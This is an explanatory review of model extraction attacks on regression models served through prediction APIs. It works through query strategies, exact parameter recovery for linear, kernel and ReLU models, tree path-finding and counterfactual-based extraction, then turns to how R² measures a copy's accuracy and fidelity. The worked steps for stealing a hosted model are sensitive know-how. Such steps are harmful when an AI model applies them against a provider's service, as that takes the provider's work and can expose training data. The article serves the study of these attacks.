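# Copying regression models through black-box queries: R², the choice of training loss, and defences

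## What does it mean to copy a regression model through queries?

A regression model takes an input and returns a number, such as a house price, a river level or the demand for electricity at noon tomorrow. Training fits the model to past cases with known answers. Companies often keep the trained model on their own servers and sell access to it through a prediction API, an interface that lets customers send inputs and receive predictions. Customers never see the model's parameters (the values set by training), but with enough predictions they can train a second model that behaves much like the first. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described the setting that much later work has kept. The attacker has only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, and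 wants a near-equivalent model for as few queries as possible.

Consider a service that forecasts air pollution. A customer submits the past 72 hours of readings from a monitoring station, and the service returns a prediction for the 73rd hour. Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) built and attacked a forecaster of this kind in *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each hour of their data held six readings (temperature, humidity and the outputs of four gas sensors), so a query consisted of 432 numbers and an answer of six. They called the hidden model the original model and the attacker's copy the substitute model. Other researchers call the original the "victim model" or "oracle" and the substitute the "knockoff", "surrogate" or "clone", according to a survey of the field's terms by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. In formulas,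 R_t(x) is the original's answer to an input x, R_s(x) is the substitute's prediction, and y is the label, which is the value the station measured in the 73rd hour.

### The attack, step by step

The attacker first needs inputs that the API will accept. For the forecaster, these are 72-hour windows, which any hourly record can supply. If no reading is missing, sliding the window forward one hour at a time through the 92 days from July to September gives 2,136 windows, each followed by a measured 73rd hour.

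Next the attacker sends the windows to the API and records each answer beside its input. Tramèr and colleagues found that Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, all 2,136 answers would have cost little more than a dollar in 2016.

The attacker then picks a type of model for the substitute and adjusts its parameters until its predictions come close to the recorded answers, the labels, or a mixture of the two. The substitute does not need the same design as the original. Takemura and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM) as their original, which is a neural network for sequences with a memory unit that preserves information over many time steps. Their first substitute was a plain recurrent network, which is simpler and retains information over fewer time steps. With some simple models, the attacker can solve equations for the parameters instead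 of training a substitute.

Finally, the attacker tests the substitute on windows held back from training. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026), a company preprint with a conventional account of extraction, gives the same sequence of steps and adds a common refinement. The attacker trains a first substitute early, then uses the remaining queries on inputs where that substitute's predictions are least certain.

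The procedure fails if any of its requirements is not met. Samuelson gives the examples of attackers who cannot construct valid inputs, who receive only heavily aggregated outputs, or who run into rate limits and monitoring. An agency that only publishes an hourly forecast for its own station reveals at most 24 input-answer pairs a day, and the attacker cannot choose the inputs. An API that accepts any 72-hour record is far more exposed.

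### What the attacker has to begin with

In the air-quality experiment, Takemura and colleagues gave the attacker three or six months of the data on which they had trained the original model, including the labels. This assumption is generous but less artificial than it sounds, because the label in a time series is the next entry in the same record. An attacker who has the inputs therefore usually has the labels too, and can wait an hour for one that is missing. Such an attacker can do label training, which means fitting a substitute to measured values without any queries. The original's answers then have to improve a substitute that may already be decent, and Takemura and colleagues expected them to help less than in the usual classification attack.

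Other attackers have only unlabelled inputs. They might have windows from a station that broke down in the 73rd hour, or want forecasts of a quantity that no public sensor measures. The original model's answers are then the only targets available to them. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) showed that, at least for image classifiers, unlabelled inputs are useful even when the attacker never submits them. With MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled examples, 250 queries were enough to copy a classifier of house-number photographs at 95.82% accuracy, while ordinary training on 4,000 queries reached 94.25%.

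How closely the attacker's data resembles the original's training data also matters. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish data from the same distribution, data on the same subject from a different distribution, unrelated data, and no real data at all. For the forecaster, these might be readings from the same station, readings from another city, share prices, and synthetic numbers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a coarser distinction between data-based attacks and data-free ones, in which the attacker invents inputs and uses the original's answers to improve them. In the image-classifier attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, inventing inputs usually took millions of queries, at least 100 for every example in the original's training set.

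It is harder to say how much knowing the model type helps an attacker. Equation solving depends on it, because the attacker has to know which equations to write down. For substitute training, the evidence is mixed. Among the earlier studies that Takemura and colleagues discuss, some found that a substitute with the original's architecture copied it best, while others got better results with a larger substitute.

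The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make, given the price, the provider's rules or the risk of detection. Oliynyk and colleagues rightly distinguish it from the number of queries an attack needs to work, since an attack that needs 50,000 queries is no threat to an API that allows only 1,000. They cite a survey of deployed systems in which outsiders could not query most models at all and some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, although unlimited access was the second most common case.

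### Accuracy and fidelity

A substitute model can be judged by its accuracy, which is how close its predictions are to the labels, or by its fidelity, which is how close they are to the original model's predictions. Suppose the original forecasts 58 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre for the 73rd hour, and the measured value is 50. A substitute that predicts 51 is more accurate than the original, while one that predicts 58 is off by 8 but has perfect fidelity on this input. Jagielski and colleagues, who based their classification of attacks on this distinction, point out that the two goals conflict whenever the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy must repeat the mistakes that an accurate model should avoid.

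For classifiers both quantities are percentages: the share of test inputs on which the substitute's class matches the true class, or matches the original's. Two real numbers almost never match exactly, so regression needs a distance instead. With squared error over N test inputs, the two become

- error against the labels: (1/N) Σ (R_s(x_i) − y_i)²
- error against the original: (1/N) Σ (R_s(x_i) − R_t(x_i))²

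and a low value of the first means high accuracy, a low value of the second high fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity only as agreement between classes and left other measures to later work. The right measure depends on the task: for models that predict the path of a vehicle, Oliynyk and colleagues suggest metres of deviation. Takemura and colleagues reported R², which rescales the squared error, and computed it against the labels. Their headline results are therefore about accuracy.

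Which goal matters depends on why the attacker wants the copy. An attacker who wants to run a competing forecast service, or to stop paying for each query, needs accuracy and has no reason to preserve the original's errors. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive theft. The other motive they describe is reconnaissance, where the attacker studies the copy to learn about the original. For example, a factory operator might want to know in which weather the official forecaster underestimates emissions. A copy that corrected those underestimates would be useless to the operator, however accurate its forecasts. The same is true for an attacker who wants to evade a fraud detector or find out whether a particular record was in the original's training data.

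Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. When Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly copied a classifier of clothing images, varying the random choices in training, agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs. A copy of a forecasting model could likewise agree with the original through a normal winter but diverge during a wildfire, which is when a reconnaissance attacker might care about agreement. The strictest goal, functional equivalence, requires identical answers on every possible input, which an average over a test set cannot establish.

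### What changes when the answer is a number

Most of the evidence about extraction comes from classifiers. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, and 47 of those attack image classifiers. The other 50 cover regression along with text models, graph models, recommender systems and more, and the reviewers describe the work outside image classification as scattered. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks by the channel through which information leaks and by the kind of data involved. Whether the model returns a class or a number is not one of its main divisions, but the difference matters and is easiest to see in distillation.

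In distillation, engineers use a large teacher model's outputs to help train a smaller student model. The subscripts in R_s and R_t stand for student and teacher. Normally the teacher's owner consents, and the student's trainers can use the original training data and look inside the teacher. A model thief can do neither, so an attack can use only those forms of distillation in which the teacher has finished training and the student receives only the teacher's outputs.

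For classifiers, those outputs can be rich. A classifier computes a raw score a_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(a_k / T) / Σ_i exp(a_i / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. Take an air-quality classifier with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for "low", "moderate" and "high" pollution. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 4 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the ranking of the two less likely classes, which a label alone does not contain, has a visible effect on the student's training. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much this extra information helps when copying a large image classifier. They trained one set of substitutes on the public labels of 10% of the ImageNet images and another on the classifier's probabilities for the same images. For the larger of their two architectures, the share of test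 images whose correct class was among the top five guesses was 83.50% with the labels and 84.81% with the probabilities.

For each window of readings, a regression model outputs one number per pollutant, in the same form as the label. Unlike a classifier, it has no softmax output to soften and no scores for the losing classes. Its predictions may still be better training targets than the measured values, which include sensor noise and the effects of chance gusts of wind that a good forecast averages out. But the predictions also include the original model's errors, so an attacker who already has the labels cannot count on a gain from using them.

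A regression model's answers also have no size limit, so a corrupted pollution forecast can be off by any amount. Takemura and colleagues saw this as a danger for any student that takes the teacher's answers as its targets. A classifier's corrupted output, by contrast, is still a set of probabilities between 0 and 1. When a classifier trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss, the gradient for each class score (at T = 1) is the difference between two probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1.

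A number can convey more information than a class, which helps the attacker. An answer from a ten-class model conveys at most 3.3 bits, whereas a pollutant level that the API reports as one of 1,000 possible values can convey almost 10. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on classifiers needed up to 100 times as many queries when they received only the class as when they also received precise probabilities. Extra digits help more against some kinds of model than others. *TrEEStealer* (2026) reports that larger regression trees are harder to extract through the API alone than classification trees, and that extracting them effectively currently requires a side channel, such as leakage from the hardware that runs the model. A tree returns the same number for every input that ends in the same leaf, so more decimals may help the attacker tell the leaves apart but do not locate the boundaries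 between them.

### Squared, absolute and smooth L1 loss

Training reduces a loss, a function that turns each error into a cost. Let e = R_s(x) − r, where r is the reference value. If r is the label y, the attacker is doing label training. If r is the original's answer R_t(x), the attacker is doing direct imitation. Three losses are common in regression:

- squared loss: e²
- absolute loss: |e|
- smooth L1 loss: ½e² if |e| < 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise

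The last is a version of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The gradient of each loss, its slope at e, determines how strongly an example shifts the substitute's prediction.

| Error e | Squared: value (gradient) | Absolute: value (gradient) | Smooth L1: value (gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 0.125 (0.5) |
| 1 | 1 (2) | 1 (1) | 0.5 (1) |
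| 6 | 36 (12) | 6 (1) | 5.5 (1) |

A batch of sixteen examples, the size used in the air-quality experiment, might have fifteen errors of 0.5 and one of 6. Under squared loss, the example with the largest error contributes 91% of the total loss and 44% of the sum of the gradient magnitudes. Its share of that sum falls to 12% under smooth L1 and 6% under absolute loss. Absolute loss is the least sensitive to outliers, but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero and stays at full size however small the error becomes. Smooth L1 has no such jump, and its gradient stops growing once the error is large, which is why Takemura and colleagues chose it.

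Smooth L1 switches from squared to absolute loss at an error of 1, so its effect depends on the units of the data. An error of 1 is large for absolute humidity in grams per cubic metre but trivial for a gas sensor with readings in the hundreds. Without rescaling, smooth L1 is therefore close to squared loss on the humidity data and absolute loss on the sensor data. Whichever of the three losses an attacker uses, they also have to choose whether to compare the substitute's predictions with the labels or with the original's answers. Takemura and colleagues applied smooth L1 to the labels, and used the original's answers only in an added term that compares the substitute's error with the original's.

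## When do the answers reveal the model exactly?

An attacker who knows the form of a model can sometimes calculate its parameters from the answers, with no training at all. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a coefficient and adds a constant, the intercept:

R_t(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n + b

The attacker chose x and the API returned R_t(x), so the only unknowns are the n coefficients and the intercept b. Each query gives one linear equation in these n + 1 unknowns. Exactly one linear model fits the answers to n + 1 queries, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. Fewer queries leave infinitely many possible models. For two inputs, the condition means that the three queries must not lie on one line, and for three inputs, that the four queries must not lie in one plane. Inputs drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy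 it with probability 1. If the API accepts zeros, the attacker can also query all zeros to get b, then set one input at a time to 1, keeping the rest at 0, to get b plus that input's coefficient.

A linear version of the air-quality forecaster would have 432 inputs, so 433 queries would be enough. Each answer contains six numbers, so the same queries would reveal all 2,598 parameters for the six outputs. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would have cost 22 cents.

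An attacker with too few queries to recover a linear model exactly can still work out some of its other answers. If an input is a weighted average of earlier queries (the weights must sum to 1 but can be negative), the model's answer is the same weighted average of the earlier answers, so the attacker can calculate it without another query.

### Rounding and nearly dependent queries

Suppose a model forecasts nitrogen dioxide from traffic x_1, in hundreds of vehicles per hour, and wind speed x_2, in metres per second:

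R_t(x) = 4.1 x_1 − 2.9 x_2 + 30.2

The attacker queries (5, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 6) and receives 44.9, 57.2 and 33.3. The first two queries differ only in traffic, so w_1 = (57.2 − 44.9) / 3 = 4.1. The first and third differ only in wind, so w_2 = (33.3 − 44.9) / 4 = −2.9. Substituting both weights into the equation for the first query gives b = 30.2.

If the API rounds its answers to whole numbers, the result depends heavily on which queries the attacker picks:

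| Queries (x_1, x_2) | Rounded answers | Recovered w_1, w_2, b |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 2), (8, 2), (5, 6) | 45, 57, 33 | 4, −3, 31 |
| (5, 2), (5.1, 2), (5, 2.2) | 45, 45, 44 | 0, −5, 55 |
| (5, 2), (9, 6), (13, 10.1) | 45, 50, 54 | 11.25, −10, 8.75 |

In the second row, the queries are too close together. Rounding can shift each answer by up to 0.5, so the difference between two answers can be off by up to 1. The attacker divides that difference by the gap between the inputs to estimate the slope, so with a gap of 0.1, an error of 1 in the difference becomes an error of 10 in the slope.

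The queries in the third row are far apart but lie almost on one line, because traffic and wind rise together. The recovered model reproduces all three rounded answers. At (7, 4), close to that line, it predicts 47.5 and the original predicts 47.3. But at (13, 2), where traffic is heavy and there is little wind, it predicts 135 and the original predicts 77.7. With unrounded answers, the same three queries would have given the right coefficients.

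Let A be the matrix with one row (x_1, …, x_n, 1) per query, θ the vector of unknown parameters and r the vector of answers, so that Aθ = r. An error δ in the answers causes an error A⁻¹δ in the parameters. The relative error in θ is at most the condition number of A times the relative error in r, and the condition number grows as the rows of A approach linear dependence.

This is a practical problem for an attacker who can submit only genuine records. If pollution repeated exactly every 24 hours, months of data would contain only 24 different windows and give at most 24 independent equations for the 433 unknowns. Real readings are less regular, but they follow daily cycles and change slowly from hour to hour, so many windows are close to combinations of others. An attacker who can invent inputs avoids this problem because, as Oliynyk and colleagues note in their 2023 survey, the inputs for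 equation solving need not be real or meaningful. If the API accepted traffic values of 0 and 100, whole-number rounding would leave an error of at most 0.01 in w_1.

### Class probabilities and regression trees

Tramèr and colleagues introduced equation solving as an attack on prediction APIs in 2016, with classifiers as the target. The basic case was logistic regression, which computes a linear score and converts it into a class probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−score)). The attacker inverts this function to recover the score, which gives the same linear equations as before. The inversion multiplies a small error in p by 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. A linear regression model returns the score itself, so the attacker doesn't need this step.

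When the model has several classes or a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear, so Tramèr and colleagues searched numerically for parameters that reproduced the returned probabilities. This search has a single best solution for multiclass logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large parameters. For a neural network, it can stop at parameters that fit imperfectly, and the attack needed several queries per parameter to get close to full agreement with the original model.

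All thirteen tasks in their equation-solving experiments involved classification. Their results for numeric answers come from two regression trees, which they extracted by a different method, path-finding.

| Model | API's answer | Size | Queries | Agreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Class probability | Up to 113 parameters | 41 on average | 100% |
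| Softmax regression, five classes | Class probabilities | 530 parameters | 530 | 100% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | Class probabilities | 2,225 parameters | 11,125 | 99.96% |
| Regression tree, medical cover | Number and confidence score | 49 leaves | 5,966, or 1,788 with incomplete inputs | 100% |
| Regression tree, bitcoin price | Number and confidence score | 155 leaves | 31,956, or 7,390 with incomplete inputs | 100% |

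A regression tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the wind speed is above 3 metres per second, and returns the number stored at the leaf where the tests end. The attacker has to find the boundaries between the leaves. Tramèr and colleagues identified each leaf by its returned number and confidence score. Their algorithm starts from a random input, varies one feature at a time and repeatedly halves the search interval to locate each point where the number or score changes. Locating one threshold to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 100 takes about 17 halvings. The algorithm explores each new leaf it reaches in the same way, until no unexplored leaves remain.

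The search can miss a split if the leaves on both sides have the same fingerprint. This was a serious problem for one classification tree, which had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct fingerprints, and the copy made with complete inputs matched it on just 92.45% of test inputs. In both regression trees, every leaf had its own fingerprint, as one would expect when the answers are real numbers.

The lower query counts in the table depend on a feature of BigML, the service that hosted the trees. BigML accepted inputs with missing values, and if a test needed a missing value, it returned the number stored at that point in the tree. The attacker could therefore start with an empty input and reconstruct the tree from the top down. Even so, path-finding takes far more queries than equation solving. Oliynyk and colleagues put it at 44 to 91 queries per parameter with incomplete inputs and 66 to 317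 without them, against 1 to 4 for equation solving. In path-finding, the attacker also has to choose each query based on earlier answers, while in equation solving all the queries can be sent in one batch.

Equation solving can also reveal the owner's regularisation setting, which controls how strongly training penalises large parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack of this kind by Wang and Gong. In ridge regression, training minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where X contains the training inputs, y the training targets and w the parameters. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so λw = Xᵀ(y − Xw). An attacker who has recovered w and has the training data therefore has n equations, one per parameter, in which λ is the only unknown.

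### Support vector regression

Support vector regression (SVR) ignores training errors below a set tolerance. The finished model depends only on the training examples whose errors reach or exceed that tolerance, which are called support vectors:

R_t(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x) + b

Here x_i is a support vector, α_i is its weight and K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Whether an attacker can solve for the model depends on K.

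With a linear kernel, K(x_i, x) is the sum of the products of matching inputs, so the expression simplifies to one coefficient per input plus an intercept. The attacker can recover these with n + 1 queries, however many support vectors there are. This does not reveal the individual support vectors, but the attacker does not need them for prediction.

A quadratic kernel gives a polynomial with squares and pairwise products of the inputs. The answers are still linear in the polynomial's coefficients. A model with n inputs has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, which is 6 for two inputs and 93,961 for the air-quality forecaster's 432 inputs. A cubic kernel on the same 432 inputs would have more than 13 million, so the method still works in principle but soon becomes impractical.

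The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²), does not reduce to a finite list of coefficients. Tramèr and colleagues tried to approximate it with such a list for classifiers, but got better results by retraining, which means fitting a substitute model to the answers.

Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, applied both approaches to SVR. They solved for the parameters when the kernel was linear or quadratic, and used retraining for kernels such as RBF. Their best-known result is an attack on an indoor positioning service that computes a user's location from Wi-Fi signals. The service encrypted its computation so that the user and the provider could not see each other's data, but this did not prevent extraction, because the user still has to receive the answer. Reith and colleagues extracted a copy they call "highly accurate"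 with 854 queries in about seven minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.09.

We cannot infer from the figure of 854 how many queries exact recovery takes, because a "highly accurate" copy need not match the original exactly. "Highly accurate" is a weaker claim than the perfect agreement in the tree experiments, and it cannot be converted into an error in metres.

An attacker can recover training data from an RBF model even though the model has no short list of coefficients. Its parameters include the support vectors, which are training examples, and an attacker can search for them numerically. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a related classifier built on 20 handwritten digits. They fitted 1,490 unknowns to 50,000 equations and obtained recognisable images of the digits. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) extends the idea to kernel regression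 and support vector machines. Its attack worked better against the RBF kernel than against a cubic one, although the cubic kernel is easier to write as a finite set of linear equations. The number of queries depends on the dimension of the training examples, and compressing the examples before reconstruction reduced both by a similar factor.

### Networks of ReLU units

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), which is zero when z is negative and z itself when z is positive. A network of such units is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is an ordinary linear model. The attacker can recover each local model with n + 1 exact answers, but even a modest network can have far too many regions to copy one by one, so the boundaries between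 regions are a better target.

Consider a network with one hidden unit:

R_t(x) = 1 + 2 max(0, 3x_1 − x_2 − 6)

If the attacker keeps x_2 at 0 and increases x_1, the answer stays at 1 until x_1 reaches 2 and then rises by 6 per unit. To find this bend exactly, the attacker measures the slope on each side and calculates where the two lines meet. The slopes with respect to x_1 and x_2 are both 0 on one side, and 6 and −2 on the other. The change, (6, −2), is proportional to the hidden unit's weights, (3, −1), and the position of the bend then gives its constant term, −6. The attacker can't tell whether the hidden weights and constant are these values or twice as large, but this doesn't matter, because doubling them and halving the output weight leaves every answer unchanged.

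The sign is harder to determine. A unit with the opposite weights would bend in the same place, and a linear term could make up the difference, because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z). In the example, the flat side shows where the unit is off. In a larger network, other units are active on both sides, so the attacker needs further queries to determine the signs. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate the second layer's inputs and repeat the procedure there.

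Oliynyk and colleagues trace this approach from Milli and colleagues' theoretical attack on two-layer networks, through Jagielski and colleagues' implementation, to methods for deeper networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the problem as code-breaking and recovered parameters up to floating-point precision, the precision of the computer's own arithmetic. Their copies were about a million times more precise than earlier ones and took a hundredth as many queries.

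That precision depends on equally precise answers. To measure a slope inside a narrow region, the attacker has to compare two inputs that are close together, which caused the failure in the second row of the rounding example. With answers rounded to two decimal places and inputs 0.01 apart, the slope can be wrong by as much as 1. Errors in the first layer also distort everything the attacker infers about the second, so small errors do more damage in deeper networks.

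In the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues compare, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of parameters. A network with 210 parameters took about 312 queries per parameter, or some 65,000 in total, while networks with tens of thousands of parameters took about 12 per parameter. At that rate, a network with 50,000 parameters would still require 600,000 queries, which is hard to hide and far above many query limits.

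The type of unit is a stricter limit. The method also works for convolutional networks and for leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat. It does not work for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which have no sharp bends. The standard LSTM uses sigmoids and other smooth functions throughout, so these attacks do not work on the air-quality forecaster.

### When the service also explains its answers

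Some services return more than a prediction. A bank that rejects a loan application might also tell the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, which is called a counterfactual explanation. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many such explanations are enough to reveal a linear classifier with p inputs. It assumes that the attacker can query any point and that each counterfactual is exactly the smallest change possible.

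The number of counterfactuals needed depends on how the service measures the size of a change. With Euclidean distance, or any other distance that is differentiable away from zero, one is enough. The shortest route to the boundary between "yes" and "no" is perpendicular to it, so the direction of the change gives the coefficients up to a common scale, and the endpoint fixes the boundary's position. A single counterfactual can provide all this information because it is a list of p numbers. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes in the inputs, the cheapest change usually alters only one input. The counterfactual then gives a point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction, and Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals suffice.

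Otto and colleagues also consider robust counterfactuals, which stay a safe margin inside the other class. The attacker then needs one robust counterfactual and one ordinary query in the differentiable case, and p + 1 of each otherwise. An earlier attack, *DualCF* (2022), extracted a linear classifier from a counterfactual and the counterfactual of that counterfactual. Otto and colleagues add proven query bounds for a much wider range of distances.

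These bounds concern yes-or-no decisions, but by the same geometry, one forecast with one Euclidean counterfactual would reveal a linear regression model completely, whether it had two inputs or 432. For example, a simplified pollution model, 4x_1 − 3x_2 + 30, returns 44 at (5, 2). Suppose the service adds that the nearest conditions with a forecast of 39 are (4.2, 2.6). The change is (−0.8, 0.6), which has a squared length of 1 and lowers the forecast by 5. The coefficients must therefore be −5 times the change, which is (4, −3), and the intercept follows from the first forecast.

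### When the attacker has to train a substitute

An attacker who has to guess the model type needs extra answers to test the guess. Some linear model will fit any n + 1 answers to independent queries, even if the original is not linear, but a further query can expose the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying several model types on the same set of answers and keeping whichever best predicts held-back answers. They used this to work out undocumented steps in Amazon's service, which sorted numeric inputs into bins before applying its classifier. For kernel classifiers, Ali's *Deconstructing Kernel Machines* showed that queries can distinguish the five most common kernels. Neither method can identify a form that is not among the attacker's candidates.

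Noise in the answers also rules out an exact solution. The attacker can reduce the error by spreading the queries widely, collecting more equations than unknowns or, if the noise is fresh each time, averaging repeated answers. For a linear model, the resulting coefficients may still be good enough for any practical purpose. Recovering a ReLU network is much more sensitive to noise because it depends on tiny differences between answers.

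The number of parameters matters mainly relative to the number of queries the attacker can make. An attacker with too few equations can't recover the exact parameters but may still get a close copy. Tramèr and colleagues fitted a face classifier with 412,160 unknowns to only 41,216 equations. Many different sets of parameters fitted those equations equally well, but the set they found happened to give probabilities within about 0.001 of the original's on the inputs they tested. An attacker who accepts a close copy is training a substitute model, which is how Takemura and colleagues attacked their LSTM forecaster.

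## What does the R² of a substitute model measure?

A typical error of 10 micrograms per cubic metre is small in a city where nitrogen dioxide ranges from 20 to 200, and useless where it stays between 30 and 50. R², the coefficient of determination, allows for this by comparing a model's squared error with that of a forecaster who ignores the input and always predicts the mean:

R² = 1 − Σ (r_i − p_i)² / Σ (r_i − r̄)²

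Here p_i is the prediction for test input i, r_i is the reference value and r̄ is the mean of the reference values. R² is 1 when every prediction equals its reference value, and 0 when the predictions have the same squared error as always predicting r̄.

Suppose a station measures 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 in five test hours. The mean is 40, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,000. A substitute predicts 14, 36, 34, 56 and 60, so it is off by 6 four times and right once. Its squared errors add up to 144, so R² is 1 − 144/1,000 = 0.856.

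A forecaster that follows every rise and fall but is always 20 too high would predict 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. Its squared errors add up to 2,000, so R² = 1 − 2,000/1,000 = −1. R² has no lower limit. Despite its name, it need not be the square of anything, as stated in the documentation for *r2_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn.

### Labels or the original's answers

R² measures accuracy when the reference values are the labels, as in the air-quality experiment, and fidelity when they are the original's answers, as in the tests by Samuelson. The same five hours show how far apart the two can be:

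| | Values in the five hours | R² against labels | R² against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | | |
| Original | 26, 24, 46, 44, 60 | 0.856 | 1 |
| Substitute A | 14, 36, 34, 56, 60 | 0.856 | 0.363 |
| Substitute B | 27, 23, 47, 43, 60 | 0.804 | 0.996 |

Substitute A, from the first calculation, is exactly as accurate as the original, but its errors are in the opposite direction, so the two models' predictions differ by 12 in four of the five hours. Substitute B's errors are in the same direction as the original's and slightly larger, so it predicts the true values less accurately than A but matches the original more closely.

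For fidelity, the denominator is the sum of squared distances of the original model's answers, rather than the labels, from their mean. That sum is 904, so A's fidelity is 1 − 576/904 = 0.363. Using A's predictions as the reference instead would give 0.584, so a researcher who passes the two lists to the function in the wrong order gets a wrong result and no warning.

### How far apart can two accurate models be?

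In the air-quality experiment, the original model scored 0.8992 and the substitute in the main result scored 0.872. Takemura and colleagues called fidelity for recurrent networks an open problem and did not measure it. But if both scores refer to the same test labels, they limit how much the two models can disagree. The limits below are derived from the two scores rather than measured in the experiment.

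Dividing every error by the standard deviation of the labels makes the mean squared error equal to 1 − R². The root-mean-square errors are then

- original: t = √(1 − 0.8992) ≈ 0.318
- substitute: s = √(1 − 0.872) ≈ 0.358

The difference between the two predictions is the difference between their errors, because the label cancels out: R_s − R_t = (R_s − y) − (R_t − y). By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square difference D between the models lies between s − t and s + t:

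0.040 ≤ D ≤ 0.675

Squared, this is between about 0.2% and 46% of the variance of the labels. Both ends are mathematically possible. The models would be closest if the substitute's error were always 1.13 times the original's, and furthest apart if it had that size but the opposite sign. In general,

D² = s² + t² − 2ρst

where ρ measures how alike the errors are, from 1 (proportional) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Converting D² to a fidelity R² also requires the variance of the original's answers. If the original's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with its answers, that variance is 89.92% of the label variance, which gives the last column:

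| Similarity of errors, ρ | Mean squared disagreement, % of label variance | R² against original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.872 |
| 0 | 22.9 | 0.746 |
| −1 | 45.6 | 0.493 |

So high accuracy does not establish high fidelity. The bottom row is unlikely in practice, though, because chance events such as gusts of wind push both models' errors in the same direction. If such events account for 8% of the label variance, the two models share most of their error, and their mean squared disagreement can be at most about 13% of the variance. R² does not measure how much of the error comes from chance events, so we can find out how close the models are only by comparing their answers.

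The limits also tighten as the original improves. If the original made no errors, accuracy and fidelity would be the same. Consistent with this, *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that more accurate classifiers led to substitutes with higher fidelity, and that substitutes learned the original's correct predictions much better than its incorrect ones. The weaker copying of errors is a problem for a reconnaissance attacker, who may want a copy that reproduces the original's mistakes.

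### A correlation of 1 with an R² of 0.75

Takemura and colleagues cite a textbook rule that an R² above 0.8 means a very strong correlation. R² equals the squared correlation r² between predictions and labels when someone fits a straight line by least squares and scores it on the same data. For a neural network scored on new data, R² and r² can differ widely. The forecaster that was always 20 too high had a correlation of 1 and an R² of −1.

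With a smaller offset of half a standard deviation, every squared error is a quarter of the variance. The correlation is still 1, but R² falls to 0.75. Predictions with the right mean that move only half as far from it as the labels do also have a correlation of 1 and an R² of 0.75. The general relation is

R² = r² − (k − r)² − (b/σ)²

where b is the average error, σ is the standard deviation of the reference values, and k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by σ. Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so R² is never higher than r². Substitute A's correlation with the original is 0.765, which gives an r² of 0.586. But A's predictions vary 1.24 times as much as the original's answers, and this costs another 0.223, leaving the 0.363 in the table.

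Both numbers can be useful to an attacker. R² measures how well the substitute predicts as it stands, while the squared correlation measures how well it could predict if the attacker corrected its offset and scale. That correction takes only a few reference values, so a provider gains only limited protection by shifting every answer by the same amount. Scikit-learn's "explained variance" lies between the two because it ignores a constant offset but penalises a wrong scale. It equals R² only when the errors average zero.

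The same problem arises with QSAR models, which predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure. *Comparison of various methods for validity evaluation of QSAR models* warns that a high r² is not enough to establish that a model is valid, and that squared measures don't show whether its predictions are too high or too low. Underestimating toxicity, like underestimating pollution, is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. The sign of the average error b shows whether a model tends to overestimate or underestimate.

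### The spread of the test data

In *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) recommend R² as the standard measure for regression in every field. On a fixed test set, R² ranks models in the same order as the root-mean-square error. They also argue that R² allows comparisons between datasets, such as one study that measures depression from 0 to 100 and another that measures it from 0 to 10.

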